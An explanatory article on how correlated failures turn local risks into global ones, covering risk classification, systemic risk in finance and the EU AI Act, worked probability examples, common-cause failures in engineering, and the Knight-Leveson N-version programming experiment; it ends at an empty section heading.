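# Local and global risks, and how correlated failures turn one into the other

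## What makes a risk local or global

People usually judge a risk by how likely the harm is and how large it would be. For large disasters, it also matters how the harm is spread across the parts of a system, such as a power grid, a banking sector or the human population. A local risk threatens only part of the system, while a global risk can harm all of it at once. Many risks that look local become global when the parts fail together, a problem familiar to engineers, financial regulators and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence (AI).

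Road accidents and pandemics lie at opposite ends of the range from local to global risks. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people each year, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026). The total changes slowly, and *Despite notable progress, road safety remains urgent global issue* (Pan American Health Organization, 2023) reported a fall of just 5 per cent since 2010. Pandemics may kill nobody for decades and then kill millions of people within a year or two, as the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 did.

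The yearly total of road deaths is steady because crashes are mostly independent. Failures are independent when knowing that one part failed doesn't help you predict whether another did. Knowing about a crash in Lima, for example, doesn't help you predict crashes in Oslo that night. With more than 3,200 deaths a day worldwide, unusually low numbers in some places offset unusually high numbers in others. If every death were independent, chance alone would typically shift a yearly total of 1.19 million by about 1,100, or 0.1 per cent. The yearly total has fallen by about 60,000 since 2010, which is far too much to be chance, so either the counting changed or something changed the risk for many road users together, such as safer cars or stricter policing.

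Infections are correlated: they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. A new strain of influenza in Lima raises the risk of infection in Oslo. The expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, does not reflect this correlation. Suppose that a pandemic has a one-in-forty chance each year of killing 47.6 million people, and otherwise kills no one. Its expected loss is 1.19 million deaths a year, the same as from road crashes. Yet a health ministry that kept records for twenty years would have a 60 per cent chance of recording no pandemic deaths, and a hospital system built for the average year would be overwhelmed in a pandemic year.

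A risk is widespread if its harms occur in many places, and global if those harms can happen together. Road deaths are widespread but not global. They occur in every country, but each crash harms only a handful of people at most, and a century's worth of crashes could not plausibly happen in one week by chance.

A risk is local or global only relative to a particular system. A crash that kills two parents and their only child is global for that family but local for their town. A national recession is global for that country's economy but local for the world's. Most writing on catastrophe treats humanity as the system, so "global" there means the whole world.

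### Scope, severity and recoverability

Discussions of disaster often conflate three properties. Scope is how much of the system the harm reaches, severity is how badly it damages the parts it reaches, and recoverability is whether the system can ever regain what it lost.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), sorts risks on a grid with scope on one axis and severity on the other, and suggests probability as a possible third. The grid grew out of a simpler one with six boxes in Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002). By "endurable" he means significant harm that does not completely ruin people's quality of life, and by "crushing" he means death or a permanent and drastic loss of that quality. The lower part of the grid holds these examples:

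| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | 0.01 °C of warming | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |

Above these rows Bostrom adds two more, for harms that reach many generations and for harms that reach all or almost all future generations. He puts ageing in the upper part of the grid, although people age and die one at a time. Scope on this grid is the number of people affected, whether one event strikes them all or a billion unconnected events strike them separately. That is a reasonable way to rank how bad things are, but working out whether losses can coincide also requires knowing how correlated they are.

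The grid also has no axis for recoverability, but its top row covers it, because nobody ever recovers from a loss that reaches every future generation. Bostrom illustrates the stakes with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger gap between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater. The two wars have nearly equal death tolls, but the first would leave 1 per cent of the population, which today is more than 80 million people, who might rebuild. The second would leave no one to do so. Gamblers and insurers use the word "ruin" for losses from which there is no recovery.

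The usual definitions of the worst risks draw on all three properties. A global catastrophic risk is one that could do severe damage to humanity worldwide. *Risk Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, gives a rough threshold of a threat to the survival of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. An existential risk, on Bostrom's definition, threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The second half of that definition can apply even if nobody dies. The short-lived worldwide tyranny in the table does not qualify, but one that differed only in never ending could.

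### Systemic risk in finance and in the EU AI Act

Systemic risk, a term from financial regulation, concerns whether a system keeps working more than how many people a disaster hurts. After the crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments asked international bodies how to recognise a bank or market whose failure would endanger the rest. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board answered in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and sale of ordinary goods and services. Under this definition, a fall in share prices counts if it weakens banks so much that they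 stop lending, but not if it only makes households poorer.

The definition in EU financial law, as summarised on EUR-Lex, is close to this one, though the Croatian National Bank cautions in *Systemic risks* (2024) that no single definition is generally accepted. Analysts sometimes picture a systemic breakdown as a row of dominoes, with each bank knocking over the next, and sometimes as a tsunami that hits all the banks together. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a textbook chapter, covers both models.

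The staff of the three bodies judged an institution's importance by its size, how easily others could take over its work, and its links with the rest of the system. They added that clusters of small institutions can matter collectively "because they fall into distress at the same time". A hundred small lenders holding the same bad mortgages may be as dangerous as one giant bank. The idea also applies outside finance, where systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working because of how its parts are connected or alike.

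The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for risks from "general-purpose AI models". These are roughly what engineers call foundation models, large AI models that a developer trains once on broad data and that many companies then build into their own products. Under the definitions in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model and sell the results. Later amendments changed neighbouring definitions but not this one, as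 the marked-up text of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* shows.

Independent experts then drafted a voluntary code, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Safety & Security Chapter*, to help developers comply. The code lists frontier capability, market impact and spread along the value chain as essential characteristics of systemic risk, and chain reactions and irreversibility as only "contributing" ones. Developers who sign it must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

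Financial regulators start with a service that society relies on and ask what could interrupt it, while the EU's legislators start with a class of product and ask what harm it might do. The two approaches can give opposite answers about whether a risk is systemic. If one group uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon, that is a systemic risk under the code, although no two AI systems have failed together. If a flaw in an older, unremarkable model stopped thousands of payroll and hospital products on the same morning, a bank supervisor would recognise the risk as systemic. The wording of Article 3 excludes that risk because it is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, although the Commission can designate particular models. A model can also keep gaining users after newer models have overtaken it and it is no longer among the most advanced.

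The legal scholar Samuel Carey, in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), draws the contrast differently. He argues that systemic risk in finance refers to failures that start inside the financial system, whereas the AI Act also covers risks that arise from a model's interactions with society. His claim about finance is wrong, at least under the regulators' own definition, because the staff of the IMF, BIS and FSB expressly included shocks from outside finance, and the Croatian National Bank gives pandemics and wars as examples. His observation that the Act shifts attention from the connections within a system to effects on society at large is better supported. He also quotes an older financial definition, from Kaufman and Scott, in which the evidence of systemic risk is correlation "among most or all parts", a test that the AI Act's definition does not include.

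### Four hard cases

A disease that killed one person in ten in every country would be global by any standard, and its toll of more than 800 million deaths would meet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe. It would probably not be existential, since nine tenths of the population would survive, along with their farms, libraries and governments. The Black Death was less evenly spread, killing perhaps a tenth of the world's people but a third of Europe's, according to CeSIA. A threshold based only on the number of deaths doesn't reflect this difference in distribution. The death of everyone in India, more than a sixth of humanity, would easily meet it even if no other country lost anyone.

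The extinction of one island people is harder to classify. It is global, crushing and final for the islanders but local for humanity, and Bostrom's grid puts genocide in the local row. However, the islanders' language and traditions are also lost to every later generation everywhere, and the grid gives the destruction of cultural heritage a much wider scope. One event can thus have two scopes, depending on which loss is measured. The case also shows that a local loss can be permanent and large.

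Whether a risk is local or global depends on how far the harm spreads. A fire at the only factory that makes a part everyone needs happens in one building, but it harms every manufacturer that runs out of the part, so the risk is global for that industry. The financial regulators' question about substitutes applies here because they were worried about firms that settle payments for everyone else and that nobody could quickly replace. The manufacturers may have nothing to do with one another, but their failures are correlated because they all depend on the same supplier. The severity of the harm depends on how much stock they have in their warehouses, and recovery depends on how fast someone can build another factory.

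Lastly, suppose that an online game goes down worldwide for ten minutes. The failures are perfectly correlated and global in scope, but almost nobody suffers. The outage belongs with the hundredth of a degree of warming in Bostrom's grid. Financial regulators would not call an equivalent banking failure systemic, because they require serious harm to the real economy. The outage should still interest an engineer, because it shows that every server depends on the same thing, and that thing may fail again when something more important depends on it.

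### From local to global

A local risk can become global in three ways. The first is a common cause, where one event or flaw makes several parts fail without any of them affecting the others, as when an earthquake cuts every power line in a province. The second is a cascade, where each failed part makes others more likely to fail, as when a bank defaults and its creditors can no longer pay their own debts. The third is a shared rule, where many decision-makers follow the same rule and so all make a mistake that one of them might otherwise have made alone.

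## How correlation changes the chance that everything fails

Suppose a country has ten regions, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in any given year. The failure could be a flood, a blackout or a lost harvest. On average one region fails per year, whether or not the failures are correlated, because the expected number of failures is the sum of the ten probabilities. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year can be anything from zero to 10 per cent.

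If ten failures are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is ten of those chances multiplied together, or 1 in 10 billion. At that rate, we would expect it to have happened once or twice since the Big Bang.

With a common cause added, there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a shock, such as a nationwide drought, that makes every region fail. For a fair comparison, each region's total risk must stay at 10 per cent, so its local risk must be slightly lower than before. A region gets through the year only if there is no shock (a 99 per cent chance) and no local failure. These two probabilities must multiply to 90 per cent, so the chance of no local failure is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 90.9 per cent, and the local risk is about 9.1 per cent (exactly 1 in 11).

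All ten regions now have about a 1 per cent chance of failing together. Almost all of that comes from the shock, since ten local failures would coincide only about once in 26 billion years. The shock has made total failure 100 million times more likely, although no region is any riskier than before and there is still an average of one regional failure a year. A single region's records would not show the change. Engineers use the beta-factor model to split failures into shared and separate ones in much the same way when they assess backup equipment.

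### Measuring correlation

The usual measure of correlation looks at two regions at a time. If failures are independent, a given pair of regions both fail in 1 per cent of years. With the shock they both fail in 1.82 per cent of years: 1 per cent from the shock, and 0.82 per cent from two local failures that happen to coincide. The pairwise correlation, written ρ (rho), takes the excess over independence and scales it so that 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two regions always fail together:

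$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both fail}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here p is each region's chance of failing. In the example, ρ is (0.0182 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.09. A correlation this low would be hard to notice, because two regions would fail together about once in 55 years instead of once in 100, and few countries have records long enough to tell those rates apart.

Correlation also affects the variance, which measures how widely the yearly number of failures scatters around its average. For n regions with the same risk and the same correlation between every pair, the variance is

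$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The first part, np(1−p), is the variance of n independent regions. The rest comes from the pairs. Each of the ten regions is paired with nine others, so even a small correlation is added many times. The shock raises the variance from 0.9 to about 1.64, which is less than double, but it makes total failure 100 million times as likely. A planner who watched only the variance would see the number of failures vary somewhat more from year to year, and would not know that the whole country now fails in one year out of a hundred.

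### The same correlation with a different worst case

The pairwise correlation does not determine how often all ten regions fail. Suppose there is no nationwide shock, but each year the weather sets a single failure rate for all regions, which then fail independently at that rate. The rate averages 10 per cent, but it is below 7.4 per cent in half of all years and above 50 per cent only about once in 500 years.

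Statisticians call this a beta-binomial model because the rate follows a beta distribution, here with parameters α = 1 and β = 9. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* describes it as one of several ways to build correlation into a count of failures. The average rate is α ÷ (α + β), or 10 per cent, and the pairwise correlation is 1 ÷ (α + β + 1), or 1/11. These and the variance match the shock example exactly, but the chance that all ten regions fail is about 1 in 92,000, more than 900 times lower than with the shock. All ten are likely to fail only if the rate is close to 100 per cent, which almost never happens.

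Suppose an inspector visits the regions one by one at the end of the year and finds that every region so far has failed. The table shows how the two cases differ in the chance that the next one has failed too.

| Failures found so far | Independent | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 59% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 94% | 31% |
| 9 | 10% | Over 99.99% | 53% |

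The average and the pairwise correlation determine only the first two rows. In the common-shock case, a second failure is strong evidence that the shock has struck, and a third makes it nearly certain. In the beta-binomial case, each failure suggests only that the year is somewhat worse than the inspector had thought. Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado use conditional probabilities of this kind in *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* to explain why standard models of loan defaults give different results.

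Groups with the same average failure rate and the same correlation can have different chances of total failure. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every possible pattern of failures for a group of interchangeable borrowers with a given default risk and pairwise correlation. By their formulas, the chance that all ten regions fail together can be anywhere from zero to 1 in 55, or 1.8 per cent. It can't be higher because all ten regions cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. The chance is zero, for example, in a country where two regions fail in 18 per cent of years, three fail in 21 per cent, and none fail in the rest. This country has the same average failure rate and correlation as the country with the droughts, but it never loses more than three regions at once.

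The range is also wide for realistic loans. Fontana and colleagues considered 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7 per cent chance of defaulting within a year (typical of a BBB credit rating) and a pairwise correlation of one sixth. To be prepared in 99 years out of 100, a lender would need to be ready for between 2 and 55 defaults, depending on the pattern of defaults. Correlation is a better guide to less extreme years. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment (2022)* found that default probability and correlation were the most important quantities for predicting the number of defaults, except at the most extreme percentile.

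### Tail dependence

The tails of a probability distribution are its ends, where the extreme values lie. Two losses have tail dependence if they tend to be extreme together. For large losses, *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) defines this using the probability that one loss is in, say, its worst 1 per cent when the other is in its own worst 1 per cent. The losses have tail dependence if this probability approaches a positive number, rather than zero, as the cut-off becomes ever stricter.

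The formal definition applies to losses that can take any size, but the ten regions illustrate the idea. Suppose five are northern and five southern, and the whole north has failed. The chance that the whole south has failed too is 1 in 100,000 if failures are independent, about 2 per cent in the beta-binomial case, and 99.9 per cent with the common shock. The two correlated cases differ this much even though the correlation between any northern region and any southern region is the same in both.

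Wind and flood damage in Florida are often unrelated because either can occur without the other, but a severe hurricane causes both. Kousky and Cooke compared the state's wind and flood insurance payments by county and month from 2002 to 2006, and found that the highest payments of each kind tended to coincide. An insurer that estimated the correlation from ordinary months would underestimate the losses it could face from a hurricane.

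The most familiar model, in which losses jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), implies zero tail dependence between any two losses that aren't perfectly correlated. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management (2010)* notes that correlation is a natural measure for normal distributions and some of their relatives, which helps explain its wide use. Many credit models assume that a normally distributed shared factor, such as the state of the economy, partly determines how every borrower fares. According to *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk (2024)*, such models typically underestimate tail dependence and therefore the largest losses, a weakness that became notorious after banks and investors mispriced mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

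### Small correlations in large groups

Insurers and banks protect themselves by pooling many risks, so that good luck in one place offsets bad luck in another. Correlation limits how far this can work. Dividing the variance formula by n² gives the variance of the share of regions that fail:

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

As the number of regions grows, the 1/n terms approach zero and p(1−p)ρ remains. At a correlation of 0.09, ten regions diversify risk only as much as about five and a half independent ones, and even a million regions diversify it only as much as about eleven. For the same reason, a thousand correlated votes can carry less information than a handful of independent ones.

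Kousky and Cooke found this pattern in US flood insurance claims from 1980 to 2006. They drew pairs of counties at random and measured the correlation between their claims, after adjusting for growth in local incomes. The average correlation was 0.04, and 91 per cent of the correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they compared the total claims of 100 random counties with those of 100 others, the average correlation rose to 0.23. With 500 counties in each group, it was 0.71. Adding up claims from many counties averages out local variation but leaves the variation they share. When the researchers replaced the claims with independent random numbers, the increase disappeared.

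Such barely detectable links are called "micro-correlations". For example, El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, connects fires in Australia with floods in California. Correlation rose less in the flood data than the formula would predict if every county were alike (a starting correlation of 0.04 should reach 0.95 with 500 counties), probably because a few counties with enormous losses dominate the totals. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, add that tail dependence also seems to grow as these claims are pooled.

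Kousky and Cooke also calculated how a small correlation changes the funds an insurer needs. Their hypothetical company has 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 claim, so it expects to pay out $1 million a year. It wants to keep its chance of insolvency below 0.5 per cent, the standard in draft EU rules at the time. It needs funds of about 1.26 times its expected claims if the claims are independent, but more than nine times if every pair of policies has a correlation of 0.1. A homeowner might accept a premium a quarter above the expected loss, but few would pay nine times the expected loss, and the market for the insurance could collapse.

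The direction of that result is more reliable than its size, because Kousky and Cooke assumed that total claims follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.1, their curve is so wide that more than a third of it lies below zero, even though total claims can't be negative. A beta-binomial model with the same claim probability and correlation cannot go below zero, and it raises the required funds to about 21 times expected claims.

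A common shock could produce the same correlation by striking only about once in a thousand years. The insurer's standard excludes events rarer than once in 200 years, so the insurer can meet it with about 1.15 times its expected claims, less than it needed when the claims were independent. When the shock comes, all 10,000 policyholders claim at once and the insurer owes $100 million, a hundred times what it expects to pay in a year.

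Fontana and colleagues used a beta-binomial model of 100 borrowers with a 0.3 per cent default risk to calculate how many defaults a lender should prepare for to be covered in 99 years out of 100. The number fell from nine at a correlation of one sixth to four at one half and zero at five sixths. The defaults had become concentrated in years too rare for this figure to include, so a bank that looked only at the figure would wrongly conclude that correlation had made it safer.

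### When correlation makes things worse

Whether correlation matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If each failed region costs the country $1 billion, and ten failures cost ten times as much as one, the expected cost is $1 billion a year whatever the correlation. In that case, a government that could borrow freely and cared only about its average costs could ignore correlation.

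But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If one of the ten regions loses its harvest, the other nine can send food. If five do, the other five may have little to spare, and if all ten do, help has to come from abroad. Mathematicians call this kind of harm convex. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that one failure causes 1 unit of harm, two cause 4, and ten cause 100. Expected harm is then 1.9 units a year if failures are independent, 2.6 with the common shock, and 10 if the regions always fail together. The beta-binomial figure is also 2.6, because the average of a square depends only on the mean and the variance. For harm that grows this way, a planner who knows each region's chance of failure needs only the pairwise correlation to calculate expected harm.

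It isn't enough if harm has a threshold, meaning that nothing terrible happens until a certain number of regions have failed. For example, a national grain reserve might be able to feed four regions but not five. The next table shows how often the ten regions would reach various thresholds. In the last column the correlation is perfect, so all ten fail or none do.

| Regions that must fail | Independent | Common shock | Beta-binomial | Perfect correlation |
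|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 62% | 53% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7.0% | 6.5% | 12.4% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 10% |
| At least 6 | 0.015% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.0% | 1 in 92,000 | 10% |

If the country can cope with four failures but not five, variable weather is twice as dangerous as the rare drought. If it can cope with five but not six, the drought is slightly more dangerous, and if it can cope with nine, the drought is more than 900 times as dangerous. So a planner needs to know this threshold before deciding which kind of correlation to worry about.

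The bottom row describes an all-must-fail system, which fails only if every part fails. A hospital's ten backup generators form such a system if any one of them can keep the lights on by itself. Correlation does the most harm here, because the system's safety depends on its parts failing independently.

The top row describes a weakest-link system, which is lost if any single part fails, like a production line with ten machines in sequence. Correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure from 65 per cent to 62 per cent with the common shock, and to 10 per cent under perfect correlation. The average number of failures is still one a year, so if several happen at once, more years must pass with none. Further failures do no more harm once the system is lost, so a factory manager should prefer ten breakdowns on one day to ten breakdowns on ten different days.

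Engineers call a system that fails when any part fails a "series" system, and one that fails only when every part fails a "parallel" system. They often assume the parts are independent because it makes the calculations easier. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) examines the errors this causes when the parts are dependent. In the ten-region example, assuming independence slightly overstates the chance that a series system fails and understates the chance that a parallel system fails by a factor of 100 million.

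Correlation helps a weakest-link system only if it rearranges failures that would have happened anyway. The example lowered each region's local risk to offset the shock, but real shocks rarely come with such a reduction. If the 1 per cent drought were simply added to the existing 10 per cent risks, the chance of at least one failure would rise slightly, from 65.1 to 65.5 per cent.

### Shared ignorance

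Failures can be correlated even when nothing physical connects them. Suppose all ten regions build their flood defences by the same method, and engineers see a 10 per cent chance that the method has a flaw that would make all the defences fail. Now suppose instead that each region uses a different method, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of such a flaw. A report on any single region would give a 10 per cent chance of failure in both cases, but the chance of losing all ten regions is 10 per cent in the first case and 1 in 10 billion in the second. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities from the ten reports would underestimate the chance of losing every region by a factor of a billion if the method was shared.

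Doubt about how common a hazard is can also correlate failures. Suppose that floods strike each region independently, but nobody knows whether the yearly risk is 1 per cent everywhere or 19 per cent everywhere, and the two seem equally likely. The chance that any one region floods is then 10 per cent. If one does, the probability that the higher rate is correct rises from 50 to 95 per cent, and the chance that a second region floods rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The pairwise correlation is 0.09, almost the same as with the drought, although no drought, storm or river links the regions. The chance that all ten flood is about 1 in 33 million, some 300 times higher than if everyone knew the risk was 10 per cent.

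Kousky and Cooke describe the same effect in a model of losses that share an unknown scale. The losses would be independent if the scale were known, but because it is unknown, each loss gives information about the others, so they are correlated. The beta-binomial model has the same structure, and it works equally well whether the failure rate changes with the weather or is fixed but unknown.

The floods themselves are independent, so this correlation comes only from the engineers' uncertainty about their shared method. Over many years, that makes a difference. A 10 per cent chance of nationwide drought each year means a disaster about once a decade, whereas a 10 per cent chance that the shared method is flawed means either that the defences will keep working or that they were never any good. But a government deciding this year whether to stockpile food doesn't yet know which is true. It faces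 the same 10 per cent chance of losing everything at once as it would from drought, and it should prepare for that.

People can do something about ignorance, unlike the weather. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty "epistemic" if the person modelling it sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and "aleatory" if not. The doubt about the flood rate is epistemic, because ten years of records from all ten regions would almost certainly settle it. The records would contain about one flood if the rate is 1 per cent and about nineteen if it is 19 per cent. Likewise, if the ten regions share a method for building their defences, they can all learn from one thorough test whether it works, whereas ten different methods would need ten tests.

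## Why backups and safeguards fail together

If a flood fills a hospital's basement and disables all three of its backup generators, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If one generator catches fire and the fire spreads to the other two, they call it a cascade. The difference is that in a cascade, the other generators would have survived if the first had kept working. A wall between the generators would therefore stop the fire from spreading but wouldn't protect them from the flood.

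### The beta factor

Suppose a nuclear plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the whole job, and each pump fails once in every 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that stops both pumps. In the beta-factor model, that shared fraction is β, each pump's total chance of failure is Q, and the chance that all n pumps fail is approximately

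$$[(1-\beta)Q]^n + \beta Q$$

For two pumps the first term is 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001, so both fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the model, adding a third pump lowers the risk by less than 1 per cent, because it shrinks only the first term, which was already negligible. If failures were independent, the third pump would make the plant a thousand times safer. Halving β would nearly halve the risk, so an engineer with money for one improvement should look for what the pumps have in common before buying another.

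The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always takes out the whole group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its handbook for risk analysts that plant operators have mostly replaced it with models that allow for partial failures. The NRC's own models use "alpha factors", the shares of failures that involve exactly one pump, exactly two, and so on. If 90 per cent of a pump's failures affect only that pump, 7 per cent also stop one of the other two and 3 per cent stop all three, then all three fail about once in 33,000 demands. The beta-factor model would give once in 10,000, because it assumes that every shared failure stops all three.

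Analysts estimate these shares from records of past failures, and they have to decide which pumps to group together. They usually group pumps that share a design or manufacturer, maintenance, surroundings or conditions of use. Some connections are easy to miss. The Sequoyah plant in Tennessee had some backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others by a steam turbine, so that losing one source of power would not stop them all. In 1998 the packing, which seals a pump's shaft, failed in both kinds. The NRC advises its analysts not to model such shared failures explicitly, because the data are too sparse, and accepts that this may understate the risk.

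### One error in every copy

On 5 May 1983 Eastern Air Lines flight 855, a Lockheed L-1011 with three engines, left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*, a warning light indicated low oil pressure in engine 2 nineteen minutes after departure, and the crew shut that engine down and turned back. The same warning then came on for the other two engines. Engine 3 stopped at 9:28 and engine 1 five minutes later, while the crew were trying to restart engine 2. The airliner descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted engine 2. It landed on that one engine, and nobody was hurt.

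Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil to give early warning of wear. Mechanics had installed the detectors on all three engines without their O-ring seals, and the engines lost their oil. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* blames the mechanics who ignored the procedure, the supervisors who had repeatedly failed to enforce it, and the airline's management.

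Eastern had plenty of warning. In a letter about the accident, the NTSB counted 12 earlier cases of oil loss on the airline's engines of this type in less than two years. Eight of them forced a crew to shut down an engine, and missing seals caused three of those shutdowns. On those three flights the mistake disabled one engine and the other two kept the aircraft flying, so the airline recorded a series of local failures. Having three engines protects an aircraft against careless work on one of them, unless mechanics repeat the mistake on all three.

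*The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure*, a synopsis by the German university group RVS, likens the case to Aeroperú flight 603. In 1996 a worker cleaning that aircraft left tape over the openings on which the pilots' altitude and speed instruments and their backups all depended. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific at night, killing all 70 people aboard.

A software mistake can reach far more copies. On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon program, which protects computers from attack. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item of data in a list that had only 20. Falcon runs in the innermost part of the Windows operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's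 estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

The crashes were a common-cause failure, because no computer passed the fault to another. The cancelled flights and postponed operations that followed were knock-on effects. The 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, so the failure was local among the world's computers, but it was global for an airline that had installed Falcon on both its main machines and its spares. As on flight 855, the thing that failed everywhere was a safety measure. Safety measures are often the most uniform part of a system, because organisations try to install them on everything.

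### Programs written separately

A second copy of a program doesn't protect against errors in the first, because it contains the same errors. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control its A310's wing flaps and slats, and the Swedish railways were using two to control signals around Gothenburg. Some supporters argued that voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

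Multi-version programming assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, describes a direct test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same errors everywhere. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

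The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when only about 127 would have been expected if failures were independent, according to a software researcher's blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026). At least three programs failed in 704 of the 1,255 cases, and eight failed in two of them. Knight and Leveson found a gap of 100.51 standard deviations between the observed and expected numbers, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

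The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but sometimes wrong on a computer because it rounds numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Of two programs with this error, one failed 231 times because of it and the other 37 times. Every time the second program failed, the first failed too, although the failures would almost never have coincided by chance. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed so far all involved both universities, so the students' training did not explain the overlap.

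### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise. They argued that the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate and the programmers had followed no proper method. They said their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, which used a stricter process, had found few identical faults.

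Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The students' programs also failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Meanwhile, a team led from NASA, which included one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written at four universities and had also rejected independence.

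One disagreement was about what counts as failure. A critic argued that a system has not produced a wrong output if a majority of its versions give different wrong answers, because no wrong answer has won the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when it needs to. Which of them is right depends on what the system can do when it gets no answer. The Gothenburg railway turned its signals red and made the trains wait when its two programs disagreed, but an aircraft about to land can't wait.

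The critics were right that students' programs of a few hundred lines are very different from commercial flight software, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that their result might not extend to other programs. But the burden of proof was on those who wanted to assume independence, and the critics had no data to support it. According to the reply, a single program failed on average in 7 cases out of 10,000, while a group of three with majority voting failed in 4 out of 100,000, or about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent, three programs of the same quality would have failed only about once in a million cases, more than 600 times less often than one program. Voting therefore helped a good deal, but assuming independence would have made the system look nearly 40 times safer than it was.

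For the most critical systems, testing can't show that backups fail independently. US aviation rules in practice allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level, and that the arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence are too weak.

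### Why separate work fails together

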